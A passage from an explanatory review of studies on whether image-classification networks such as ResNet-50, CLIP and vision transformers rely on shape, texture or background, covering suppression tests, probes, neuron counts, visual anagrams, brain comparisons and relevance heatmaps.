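Standard ResNet-50 loses by far the most accuracy when shuffling destroys local shape. It loses slightly more without texture than without global shape, so only the local shape result is evidence against a texture bias. People also lose the most accuracy without local shape, but still keep 76% of it.

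The pattern holds for most ImageNet classes. Averaged over all 1,000, a ResNet-50 kept 24% of its accuracy without local shape and 62% without texture, and 88% of the classes lost more accuracy from shuffling than from removing texture. The exceptions included corn, zebra and spider's web, whose patterns survive being cut up. The scoring rule somewhat affects the size of the effect but not the order of the cues. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its category had a probability above 0.5. When they took the most probable category instead, standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape rather than 28%.

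Shuffling also adds straight seams between the squares, which ordinary photos lack. To measure their effect, the researchers copied only the seams of a shuffled photo, two pixels wide, onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the seams alone reduced standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. Up to half of the loss may therefore have little to do with the rearrangement of shape, although the seams also interrupt some contours. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% of its accuracy with the seams and 35% with full shuffling, so the rearrangement matters much more than the seams for this network.

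The seams may help explain an apparent conflict with Brendel and Bethge, whose VGG-16 lost only about 11 points of accuracy when they scrambled the layout of photos but kept the local patterns intact. Cutting through the parts apparently reduces a CNN's accuracy much more than rearranging them does.

### Modern training, CLIP and other kinds of image

Modern training, with longer runs and much stronger alterations of the photos, raised the accuracy ResNet-50 keeps without local shape from 28% to 62%, with no change in architecture. An ordinary vision transformer does about as well, at 64%, so attention between patches does not explain the difference here. CLIP comes closest to people on the two shape tests and the texture test, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on captions draws it towards the meaning of a picture. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, however, also had modern training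 and still depend heavily on local shape.

Modern training may help partly because it gives networks practice with images similar to the test images. The modern ResNet-50 recipe includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photo into another, and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. A network trained this way has seen many straight cuts through objects before it is tested on shuffled photos. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities may affect their results for pretrained networks.

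The same change in training barely affects a network's preference for shape over texture. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured the shape bias of 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. The baseline had a shape bias of 21%, and a network trained with a recipe from the same family as Burgert's modern one had 20%. A conflict test would therefore show almost no difference between two kinds of training that produce very different results under shuffling.

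Gavrikov and Keuper also found that the networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photos. This suggests that relying on texture can be useful, at least for photos like those in the training set.

Style transfer requires objects with a recognisable outline and a recognisable surface, whereas a suppression test works on any labelled images. Burgert and colleagues used this to compare ResNet-50s trained on everyday photos, medical images and remote sensing, which means pictures of the ground from aircraft or satellites. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so the researchers corrected for guessing:

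$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

For instance, if accuracy on ten equally common classes falls from 90% to 50%, the relative accuracy is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50%.

On everyday photos, shuffling lowered performance the most. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and hardly better than chance with only colour. The medical networks depended more on colour, which matters for stained tissue and skin, except on chest X-rays, which are grey. Smoothing caused moderate losses on tissue and blood cells but small ones on retinas and skin. In remote sensing, it caused large losses on all five datasets, probably because classes such as fields and residential areas are recognisable more by their patterns than by their outlines.

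Pretraining on ImageNet made the remote-sensing networks up to 20% less sensitive to the loss of texture or colour. Reliance on a cue thus depends on the network, its training data and its task, and few people would call texture a shortcut in a satellite image of farmland.

### Matching the damage

Suppressing a cue lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on how much the network relies on the cue and how much class information the operation destroys. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that Burgert and colleagues compared operations that may have destroyed different amounts of class information. Image statistics cannot establish whether they did. When Jiang and colleagues moved a photo five pixels sideways, the object remained just as recognisable, but the shape scores fell sharply because the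 edges no longer lined up with those of the original.

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is a proposed common scale for how much harder an operation makes it to separate the classes. Its calculation does not involve the networks under test. A fixed procedure divides each photo into regions and describes them with wavelets, small wave patterns that capture detail of different sizes and directions. Two standard statistical methods then reduce this description to at most 15 numbers, chosen to separate the 16 categories of clean photos as well as possible. Photos with a cue suppressed go through the same steps, with every setting fixed in advance.

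Let $z_i$ be the position of photo $i$ in this space, $\mu_k$ the mean position of the $n_k$ photos in class $k$, and $\mu$ the mean of all photos. The scatter between classes and the scatter within them are

$$S_B = \sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 .$$

Their ratio $J = S_B / S_W$ is large when the classes form tight, distant clusters. The index is

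$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{condition}}}{J_{\text{clean}}} .$$

In a simple example, one number gives the position of each of four photos, two of cats and two of trucks. Before blurring, the cats lie at −3 and −1 and the trucks at 1 and 3, so the class means are −2 and 2 and the overall mean is 0. Then $S_B = 2 \times 4 + 2 \times 4 = 16$ and $S_W = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$, so $J = 4$. After blurring, the cats lie at −2 and 0 and the trucks at 0 and 2. The class means become −1 and 1, $S_B$ falls to 4 and $S_W$ stays at 4, so $J = 1$. The SDI of the blur is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If a distortion of the shapes also has an SDI of 0.75, and a network keeps 60% of its accuracy under the blur but 70% under the distortion, Jiang and colleagues would conclude that the network relies more on texture than on shape.

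They used Gaussian blur to suppress texture. To suppress shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly and so avoids seams. They applied both operations at many strengths to 800 photos selected by Burgert's procedure and tested five CNNs: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4. At similar SDI values, all five lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. This suggests that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

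### How much the matching explains

Much of the reversal comes from the choice of operations. Even before matching by SDI, at one representative setting of each operation, four of the five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. EfficientNet was the exception, keeping 75% under blur and 73% under distortion, and it lost more from blur only after matching.

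Grid distortion is probably the more important of the two replacements. Burgert and colleagues had already repeated their comparison across the three kinds of image with Gaussian blur in place of the bilateral filter and patch rotation in place of shuffling, and the results closely resembled the original ones. Rotation, like shuffling, breaks contours at every boundary between squares, whereas grid distortion bends contours but keeps them connected. A wheel becomes an uneven ring, and much of the local shape on which CNNs seem to depend may survive. The correlation between the original and distorted edges falls to 0.015, which could mean that distortion destroys almost all shape, but the five-pixel shift shows that such scores can also fall sharply when edges merely move.

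Blur, too, affects more than one cue, because it softens outlines as well as surfaces. By Burgert's scores, it preserves only 66% of shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore be a loss of shape.

SDI depends on handcrafted wavelet features, which may not contain the class information that networks or people use. These features also record where each detail lies in the image, so moving an edge changes them even if the object remains easy to recognise. If SDI overstates the damage from distortion for this reason, the matching procedure will pair a mild distortion with a severe blur, and CNNs will appear to rely on texture whether or not they do.

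Jiang and colleagues also fitted the space to the same 800 clean photos from which they computed $J_{\text{clean}}$, using up to 512 dimensions in an intermediate step. With so many dimensions for so few photos, some of the clean separation is probably a chance fit, which any alteration would spoil. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but changing the measure doesn't test the choice of features or operations. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, networks, photos and features they used. A more direct check would be to compute the SDI of patch shuffling and the bilateral filter, and compare the original two operations at equal SDI values.

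Their objection to unmatched comparisons still holds. Without a common scale, we can't tell which cue ResNet-50 relies on more from the fact that it keeps 28% under one operation and 80% under another. Comparing networks under the same operation avoids this problem, because every network receives the same damaged photos. On such comparisons, the two studies largely agree. Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than CNNs under both blur and distortion, though the gap under distortion appeared mainly at high SDI. They also used brain scans of eight people looking at photos to fit models that predict the brain's responses from a network's activations. Both operations made these predictions worse, but less so for transformers than for CNNs.

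### Is the architecture to blame?

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, an ICML position paper, Kayyam (2026) defends a stronger form of the texture hypothesis. Kayyam argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of CNNs and that more data or altered training photos will not remove it. Small filters favour local patterns, and pooling, which merges neighbouring activations, discards the exact positions that define an object's overall form.

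Kayyam ran both kinds of test on pictures of 28 by 28 pixels to avoid the complications of natural photos. In the training set, every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so a network could get every answer right using either cue alone. Size and position varied at random. Kayyam trained four kinds of network on 5,000 pictures: a CNN, a small vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (a network without convolution, in which every unit receives the whole image) and a sparse CNN, which limits how many units can be active. Kayyam then tested them on four sets of pictures: one where the cues agreed, one where they conflicted, one with only texture and one with only shape.

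All the networks scored nearly 100% when the cues agreed. When the cues conflicted, the networks classified by texture, and their accuracy on shape fell sharply. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so for these pictures the conflict test and the suppression test both showed greater reliance on texture. The sparse CNN relied more on shape than the ordinary one, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of pictures of clothes.

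The comparison between texture-only and shape-only pictures is not quite even. A patch of stripes has an outline, which would reveal a shape, so Kayyam filled the whole frame of the texture-only pictures with the pattern. They therefore contain more texture than the training pictures, while the shape-only pictures contain no extra shape. Wolff and Wolff had found that the number of pixels a cue covers strongly affects which cue a network follows.

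The experiment also gives little support to the claim about architecture. The multilayer perceptron has no small filters or pooling, yet it too did better with texture alone. Something other than convolution must explain this result, perhaps how easily a network can extract each cue from these pictures. Kayyam deliberately trained every network without altered images, so the experiment cannot show that training with them would fail.

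Other studies kept the architecture fixed and varied the training. Training on the stylized images of Geirhos and colleagues or the altered photos of Hermann and colleagues greatly increased ResNet-50's shape bias, and the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper studied had shape biases from 13% to 81%. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so texture bias returns on new kinds of image. Testing this claim requires a measure of global shape sensitivity on which a network cannot score higher merely by ignoring texture.

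### Local contours and global form

All three studies distinguish the cue that wins a conflict from the information a network can use when no conflict exists, and all accept that suppression leaves some of the cue behind. None of their results shows a standard CNN recognising objects chiefly by overall form. Burgert and colleagues found that standard ResNet-50 depends on local shape and can do without much of the global shape. They suggest that this dependence appeared as a texture bias in the cue-conflict test because the test's "textures" contain pieces of contour. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam makes the related point that evidence for shape bias usually reflects local fragments. Jiang and colleagues' finding that CNNs tolerate bent but unbroken contours better than blur is also consistent with reliance on local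 shape, although they did not test local and global shape separately.

Kim and colleagues found a similar confusion in the cue-conflict images themselves. Across many networks, accuracy on the "shape" category correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not with accuracy on silhouettes. A network with a high shape bias may therefore be good at using contours rather than at recognising whole objects.

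A local cue can be either texture or shape. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) therefore compared local with global features rather than texture with shape. When they ranked ImageNet classes by how much scrambling hurt recognition, the most sensitive classes were not always the ones people would expect to depend on shape.

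Rearranging a silhouette can disturb its global form while leaving most of its contours whole. Baker and Elder made what they called Frankenstein images by cutting silhouettes in two, flipping the lower half and rejoining the pieces. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, reports that people recognised these images much less well than whole silhouettes, while networks did about equally well on both. However, the method barely changes symmetrical objects, and silhouettes are unfamiliar inputs for networks trained on photos.

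*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter test. The researchers used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network that only counts local patterns cannot tell them apart. A network scores a point only if it names both objects correctly, which would happen by chance for about 1% of pairs. BagNets, which cannot combine distant parts, scored between 1% and 6%, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7%.

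Stylized training, adversarial training and sparse activations all raised shape bias but hardly changed this score. That supports part of Kayyam's reply, since these methods can change whether a network classifies by shape or texture when the two conflict, without making it better at recognizing global form. It also suggests why the sparse CNN's advantage did not carry over to other datasets.

Training can still make a large difference. A vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6%, while one of the same type and size trained on captioned pictures with a method called SigLIP scored 77.8%, though their accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same. The best networks in the study were all transformers trained on captions or without labels, so architecture may also matter, but it cannot explain the difference between these two networks because they have the same architecture.

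Doshi and colleagues also intervened inside DINOv2, one of the high-scoring transformers. Its score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers draw information only from patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked only those nearby patches.

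## What hidden layers encode about shape and texture

A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant may still represent the cat's outline in its hidden layers. The classification alone doesn't show whether it does, because the last layers may not use information that earlier layers computed. Hermann and colleagues, whose training experiments traced most of the texture bias to the training data, therefore also trained linear probes on the hidden layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50.

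Both networks were trained on ordinary ImageNet photos with central crops, and the researchers kept their weights fixed. They ran the cue-conflict images through each network and trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the shape category and the other to predict the texture category. There are 16 categories, so random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. The table compares the probes' results with the networks' own classifications of these images.

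| | Probe names shape | Probe names texture | Network answers shape | Network answers texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (probe on convolutional layers) | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 (probe before the final pooling) | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks were not, so which cue ranks higher is more informative than the size of the gap. In AlexNet, a probe can decode shape from the activations more accurately than texture, even though the network itself gives the texture answer more often than the shape answer.

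Shape also becomes harder to read towards the output. In AlexNet, the probe's accuracy on shape fell through the fully connected layers, which follow the convolutions and produce the label. In ResNet-50, it fell across the final pooling step, which averages each activation over all positions in the image. Because averaging is linear, this step can lose linearly readable information but can't add any. The fall suggests that some of the shape information was in the positions of the activations.

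*The representation of object drawings and sketches* (2020) found a similar pattern in CNNs, which represented drawings and photos similarly in their intermediate layers but not in later ones. When the researchers fine-tuned only the later layers on drawings, the networks could recognise them using features that the earlier layers had learned from photos. The earlier layers already encoded the necessary shape information, but the later layers had not learned to use it before fine-tuning.

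### Counting shape and texture neurons

A successful probe shows that some combination of a layer's activations predicts shape, but not how much of the layer represents shape. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how many neurons do. A neuron here is one of the 2,048 numbers that describe an image after ResNet-50's last convolutional stage.

They started with PASCAL VOC, a photo collection in which people have outlined the objects, and kept the photos that contain a single object. They then used style transfer to redraw each photo with five different textures. Two versions of the same photo with different textures form a shape pair, and two photos of different kinds of object with the same texture form a texture pair.

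A neuron that encodes shape should have similar values for both members of a shape pair. For example, if it is strongly active for a horse covered in bubbles, it should also be strongly active for the same horse covered in stripes. If $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ are the values of neuron $i$ on the two members of a pair, their correlation over many pairs, $\rho_i$, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the two values always rise and fall in proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

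Each neuron gets one correlation from the shape pairs and another from the texture pairs. The correlation gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which is how much one value reduces the uncertainty about the other:

$$\text{MI}(z_i^a, z_i^b) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho_i^2).$$

A correlation of 0.8 gives a bound of −½ log 0.36, or about 0.51 with natural logarithms (0.74 bits), while a correlation of 0.5 gives only 0.14 (0.21 bits).

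To get from correlations to neuron counts, Islam and colleagues add up the correlations over all neurons, which gives a shape score $s_{\text{shape}}$ and a texture score $s_{\text{texture}}$. A baseline score $s_0$, set by the number of neurons in the layer, stands for everything else. A softmax turns the three scores into shares of the layer's $|z|$ neurons:

$$|z_k| = |z|\,\frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_{\text{shape}}}+e^{s_{\text{texture}}}} .$$

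The sums have to be scaled down before this step, because otherwise the factor with the largest score would be assigned almost all the neurons in the layer. If the scaled texture score is 0.68 higher than the shape score, texture gets about twice as many neurons as shape, since $e^{0.68}$ is about 2. A standard ResNet-50 gives roughly this result.

| Network | Shape neurons | Texture neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
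| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, trained on stylized images | 536 | 477 |
| ResNet-50, trained on both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 376 | 640 |
| ResNet-152, a deeper network | 371 | 661 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 276 | 841 |

Training on stylized images reversed the order of the two cues, so it changed the hidden layers as well as the answers. Deeper networks had slightly more shape neurons. Network Dissection, which matches individual neurons to labelled concepts, identified fewer texture neurons, but its results mostly matched the finding that networks limited to small patches have more of them.

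### What the counts mean

The standard ResNet-50's count of 349 shape neurons is an estimated share of the layer and doesn't identify which neurons encode shape. Because a softmax produces the shares, even a network that encoded no shape would get a count above zero. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches can't represent the outline of anything much larger than a patch, yet it gets 276 shape neurons, so 276 is close to what a network can score without global shape. The standard ResNet-50 is 73 above that baseline and the one trained on stylized images is 260 above it, a much larger relative difference than the raw counts of 349 and 536 suggest.

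Softmax shares also have a fixed total, so raising one lowers the others. If stylized training had raised only the shape score, texture would still have dropped from 692 neurons to about 616. It actually dropped to 477, so most of the fall reflects weaker correlations on the texture pairs.

The bound on mutual information assumes that a neuron's values follow a Gaussian distribution. This is doubtful after a ReLU, where no value is negative and many are exactly zero. A neuron's values for two images may also share information that a correlation misses. Both problems weaken the interpretation of the counts as amounts of information. They matter less for the counts themselves, which come from the correlations.

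The choice of images is probably a greater problem. Both images in a shape pair come from one photo, so they share the object's position and size and the background layout as well as the object's outline. A neuron that encodes only "large object on the left" would count towards shape. Images in a texture pair share colours as well as surface patterns. Pairs made from another photo collection, or with another style transfer method, could give different counts for the same network.

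### Where and when shape appears

Islam and colleagues repeated the count at each of ResNet-50's five stages. With ImageNet training, the share of neurons encoding shape rose gradually from 12.5% in the first stage to 17.0% in the last, while the share encoding texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. Training on stylized images left the first three stages almost unchanged but raised the shape share to 17.7% in the fourth stage and 26.2% in the fifth.

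An increase in how easily shape can be decoded through the convolutional stages is consistent with the decrease that Hermann and colleagues measured. They probed ResNet-50 from the end of the last convolutional stage onward, and shape became harder to decode only after that point.

To see how the shares change during training, the researchers measured 18 copies of the network saved over 90 passes through the training photos. Early on, the last stage was very sensitive to texture. Its shape share then grew and its texture share shrank, faster with stylized images than with ordinary ones. In the fourth stage of the ImageNet network, the shape share hardly changed. The last stage of a network that ends up texture-biased therefore becomes less sensitive to texture during most of its training.

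### Recovering the outline

The counts cannot show whether a network represents the whole outline of an object or only pieces of it. Islam and colleagues tested this by training read-outs, small networks of one or three convolutional layers, on the frozen activations of a larger network. One read-out had to mark which pixels belong to an object, and another had to give the class of every pixel, such as "bird" or "horse".

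The score is the intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. If each region has 100 pixels and they share 80, together they cover 120 and the score is 67%. The scores below are averages over the regions' categories, for ordinary photos and a three-layer read-out.

| ResNet-50 | Outline | Class of each pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
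| Untrained | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained on stylized images | 76.4% | 53.7% |
| Trained on both, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 77.8% | 58.0% |
| Trained together with the read-out | 82.2% | 68.1% |

The ImageNet network was not trained to mark outlines, but its activations are nearly as useful for marking them as those of a network trained for the task. Part of every score in the table comes from the read-out, however, because a read-out with three layers can compute a good deal from almost any activations. Even the untrained network scores 58.0%. With a single-layer read-out, the ImageNet network's outline score drops to 70.6%.

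Stylized training gave ResNet-50 more shape neurons and a strong shape bias, but not a better outline on ordinary photos. On stylized photos it did better than the ImageNet network, with 60.3% against 45.7% for the outline and 26.4% against 8.5% for the class of each pixel. These are still low scores for a network that usually goes by shape. In one example, it correctly labelled a stylized picture "bird", but the read-out recovered only part of the bird and assigned some of its pixels to other classes. A correct label based on shape therefore doesn't imply that the network encodes the whole outline. A few distinctive contours, such as a beak and a wing, may be enough, which fits the other evidence that CNNs rely on local shape. (A failed read-out is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more powerful read-out might have found the rest.)

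Outlines also emerge earlier in the network than classes. With one-layer read-outs, the outline score was about the same in the fourth stage (70.8%) and the fifth (70.6%), while the class score rose from 33.9% to 50.9%. The first stage's outline score of 44.7% is no higher than the 48.0% that a one-layer read-out gets from the last layer of an untrained network, although the paper calls the amount of shape information in the early stages surprising. Still, the early stages seem to hold some detail that the last one loses, since combining stages two to five raised the outline score to 77.3%.

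The network learned most of this early in training. After 10 of the 90 passes through the training data, the outline score was 77.1% and the class score was 52.9%. By the end, they were 79.4% and 60.0%.

Islam and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing whether a network uses the shape and texture information it encodes. They ranked the neurons by their mutual information for shape and for texture, kept only the top few per cent from one of the two rankings, and trained new read-outs on those neurons. The read-outs did better with the texture neurons in the ImageNet network and with the shape neurons in the network trained on stylized images. The researchers conclude that the second network relies more on its shape neurons.

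The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the experiment changed the input to a new read-out and measured the read-out's performance. It didn't test the network's own labels. To show that the network uses its shape neurons, the researchers would have to remove them and check whether it still labels the images correctly. Oddly, texture neurons also worked better than shape neurons for finding an object's outline in the ImageNet network. "Texture neuron" may be a poor name for a neuron that keeps its value across two photos with the same surface but evidently also carries information about where the object ends.

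### From pieces to whole objects

In all these measurements, a network could score well on shape by encoding only fragments of contour. The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues rule this out because the two pictures in a pair differ only in how their pieces are arranged. The researchers scored 86 networks on these pairs and also looked for the point at which a network's activations begin to depend on the whole arrangement.

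They compared activations with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They used 60 picture pairs of each of the following types:

- anagram pairs, with the same pieces but different objects
- same-object pairs, such as two wolves made of different pieces
- unrelated pairs, with different pieces and different objects.

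If a layer encodes mainly the pieces, anagram pairs should be the most similar. If it encodes the object, same-object pairs should be.

EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained on captions, named both pictures correctly in 77.8% of pairs. In its early layers, anagram pairs, which share every piece, were the most similar. Just past the middle, same-object pairs became more similar than unrelated ones, and in the later layers they overtook the anagram pairs. By the end, anagram pairs were no more similar than unrelated pairs. In ResNet-50, which scored much lower, anagram pairs were the most similar at every layer, and same-object pairs were only slightly more similar than unrelated ones at the last layer.

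In networks with higher anagram scores, the object tended to have more influence on the last layer (a correlation of 0.80) and the pieces less (−0.70). Some of this is unavoidable, because a network that labels both wolves "wolf" has to represent them similarly at some point before the label. The layer-by-layer curves are more informative because they show that the shift from pieces to object comes late in a good network and never happens in ResNet-50.

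Similarity measures, like probes, show what a network encodes. The experiment in which Doshi and colleagues cut DINOv2's patches off from distant ones also gives evidence about what the network uses, because it changes the computation and measures the effect on the answer. They left the class token, a list of numbers that gathers information from all the patches and summarizes the picture, unrestricted. Blocking the distant patches still changed the class token, and both this change and the loss of accuracy were much smaller in early and late layers than in the middle ones. An ordinary vision transformer trained on labels, which had a much lower anagram score, depended less on distant patches.

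DINOv2 therefore uses long-range information to recognise these pictures. However, the intervention cuts off everything that distant patches contribute, including colour and background, so it doesn't isolate a representation of global shape. The anagrams also cover only nine categories and come from one image generator.

The anagram score also predicted other behaviour better than shape bias did. It had a correlation of 0.76 with a network's preference for the object over the background, compared with 0.32 for shape bias, and of 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62. The best networks approached human performance on the anagrams, but they may not on other tests. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes a study led by Biyu He at New York University in which over 200 networks all did worse than people when only global shape was available.

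### Comparisons with brains and human perception

CNN activations predict brain responses to pictures fairly well. A shared sensitivity to texture could explain this match, though many researchers have taken it as a sign that networks and brains recognise objects in similar ways. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested the texture explanation in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*. They recorded electrical signals from the scalps of 57 people (EEG) who looked at three versions of 200 photos: the original, the object without its background, and a synthetic texture with the photo's local patterns but no recognisable object.

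The researchers gave the same images to four CNNs and a vision transformer. For the brain signals and for each network layer, they tabulated how much the responses to each pair of images differed. They then fitted a model to predict the brain's table from the network's and tested it on people and images left out of the fitting.

When people looked at the original photos, the networks' activations for those photos predicted the brain responses only slightly better than their activations for the textures did. The predictions were best when people looked at textures. A network can therefore predict these EEG recordings without representing the object. But EEG combines activity from large areas of the brain, and a finer recording might separate object from texture.

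*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) takes the same position in its title. It starts from the observation that networks that recognise objects better do not reliably predict neural responses better. If shared object recognition explained the match between networks and brains, they should. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a consistent result from direct recordings in macaques. Using objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently, it found a texture bias in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.

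If the human visual cortex resembles the monkey's in this respect, people also encode a lot of texture in the areas used for object recognition. Yet they nearly always chose shape in the cue-conflict test. Brains, like networks, can therefore encode a cue without relying on it, so a close match between a network and brain recordings is weak evidence of which cue the network uses.

The texture explanation also has a difficulty, because the CNNs that best match the brain do not represent textures in the most human-like way, as they should if a shared representation of texture were behind the match. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) compared many CNNs on how well their texture representations capture what people perceive, and found no relation to Brain-Score, a standard measure of similarity to the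 visual system.

Transformers may be closer than CNNs to human texture perception. In a second study, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues compared one CNN, VGG-19, with three transformers: CLIP, DINOv2 and the image generator iGPT. They used three algorithms to make simpler versions of 5,640 texture photos, ranging from fairly realistic images to patterns of black and white squares.

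Their measure, information imbalance, tests whether images that are neighbours in one set of activations are also neighbours in another. For each image $i$, they find its nearest neighbour in the first set and look up that neighbour's rank $r_i$ by distance in the second:

$$\text{II} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about half of $N$ and the imbalance is about 1. With 5,640 images and an average rank of 282, the imbalance is 0.1. Subtracting the imbalance from 1 gives a similarity score. For the photos and the two more realistic synthetic versions, this score was at least 0.9 in CLIP, and the other transformers showed the same pattern. In VGG-19 it was about 0.1.

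The researchers then showed 51 people three grey textures for 200 milliseconds and asked which was the odd one out. People easily spotted the black and white squares but often confused the photos with the more realistic synthetic versions. Their accuracy correlated strongly with the imbalance in all three transformers but not significantly with the imbalance in VGG-19.

De Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture explains the difference, but training or the handling of activations could also explain it. CLIP, unlike VGG-19, learned from captioned web pictures. The researchers also average the transformers' activations over all patches, which discards position, but describe no such step for VGG-19. Two samples of the same texture have similar statistics but different details at each position, so they would look unrelated if the activations kept their positions. Each correlation with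 human accuracy also rests on only six points, one for each pairing of the four kinds of texture.

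## Backgrounds, source tags and hospital marks found with heatmaps

Backgrounds are easier to test than textures, because researchers can cut an object out of one photo and paste it into another. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020), using photos from nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and insects. They pasted each object onto two backgrounds, one taken from a random photo in the same group and the other from a random photo in any group. Both versions have rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in a model's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's content.

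A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 82.3% of the objects correctly on matching backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones, a gap of 6.0 points. Across networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine groups alone. Neither ImageNet's finer classes nor its larger number of photos explained much of this difference.

The effect is much larger when someone picks the background to cause an error. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network assign the object to the background's group. The most effective insect background made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects as "insect".

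A network classified about 35% of the photos correctly in their original form but incorrectly once the object was on a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needs the background to classify these photos correctly. This is probably an overestimate, because the 35% also includes errors caused by the pasting itself and by misleading new backgrounds.

More accurate networks were better at classifying a photo from its background alone, yet they lost less accuracy when the background changed. Training networks on objects paired with random backgrounds removed most of their dependence on the background but made them less accurate on ordinary photos.

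A newer benchmark varies how badly the object and background fit together. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the distance between ImageNet classes by how differently ten trained classifiers represent them. They then pasted objects from increasingly distant classes onto each background. In all 35 networks, including CLIP, accuracy fell as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 points overall. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, accuracy rose with distance instead. Distances based on language or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of classes gave different curves.

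Bersch and colleagues also read off a class from each patch in the last layer of a vision transformer. In some of the network's errors, many patches gave the right class but the class token, which produces the answer, did not. In these cases the network encoded the object but failed to use that information. However, most of the extra errors at greater distances were on pictures where few patches showed any sign of the object.

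### Passing relevance back to the pixels

A background swap can only test a cue that researchers already suspect. To find unsuspected cues, they can draw a heatmap of how much each input pixel contributed to a decision. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) did this with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

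LRP starts from the network's score for a class, such as "horse", and passes this score back one layer at a time under the name of relevance. Let $R_j$ be the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ the amount that neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to its activation, typically an activation multiplied by a weight. Neuron $i$ then receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j .$$

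Each neuron hands on all of its relevance, so the total stays the same in every layer, and the pixel scores add up to the network's output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

Suppose the score for "horse" is 6, and two hidden neurons contribute 4 and 2 to it. The first neuron gets three quarters of its input from pixel A and one quarter from pixel B, while the second gets all of it from pixel B. Pixel A then receives a relevance of 3, pixel B receives 1 + 2 = 3, and the total is still 6. Pixels that count against the class can receive negative relevance.

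A heatmap depends partly on the rules its makers chose, because there are many ways to divide a fixed total of 6 between two pixels. For some layers, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rule that spreads a neuron's relevance equally over its inputs, which also preserves the total.

Relevance also differs from the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel changed slightly. In a network that played the Atari game Breakout, LRP highlighted the ball, while the gradient highlighted the area around it, where moving the ball would have changed the output most.

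### The tag on the horse photos

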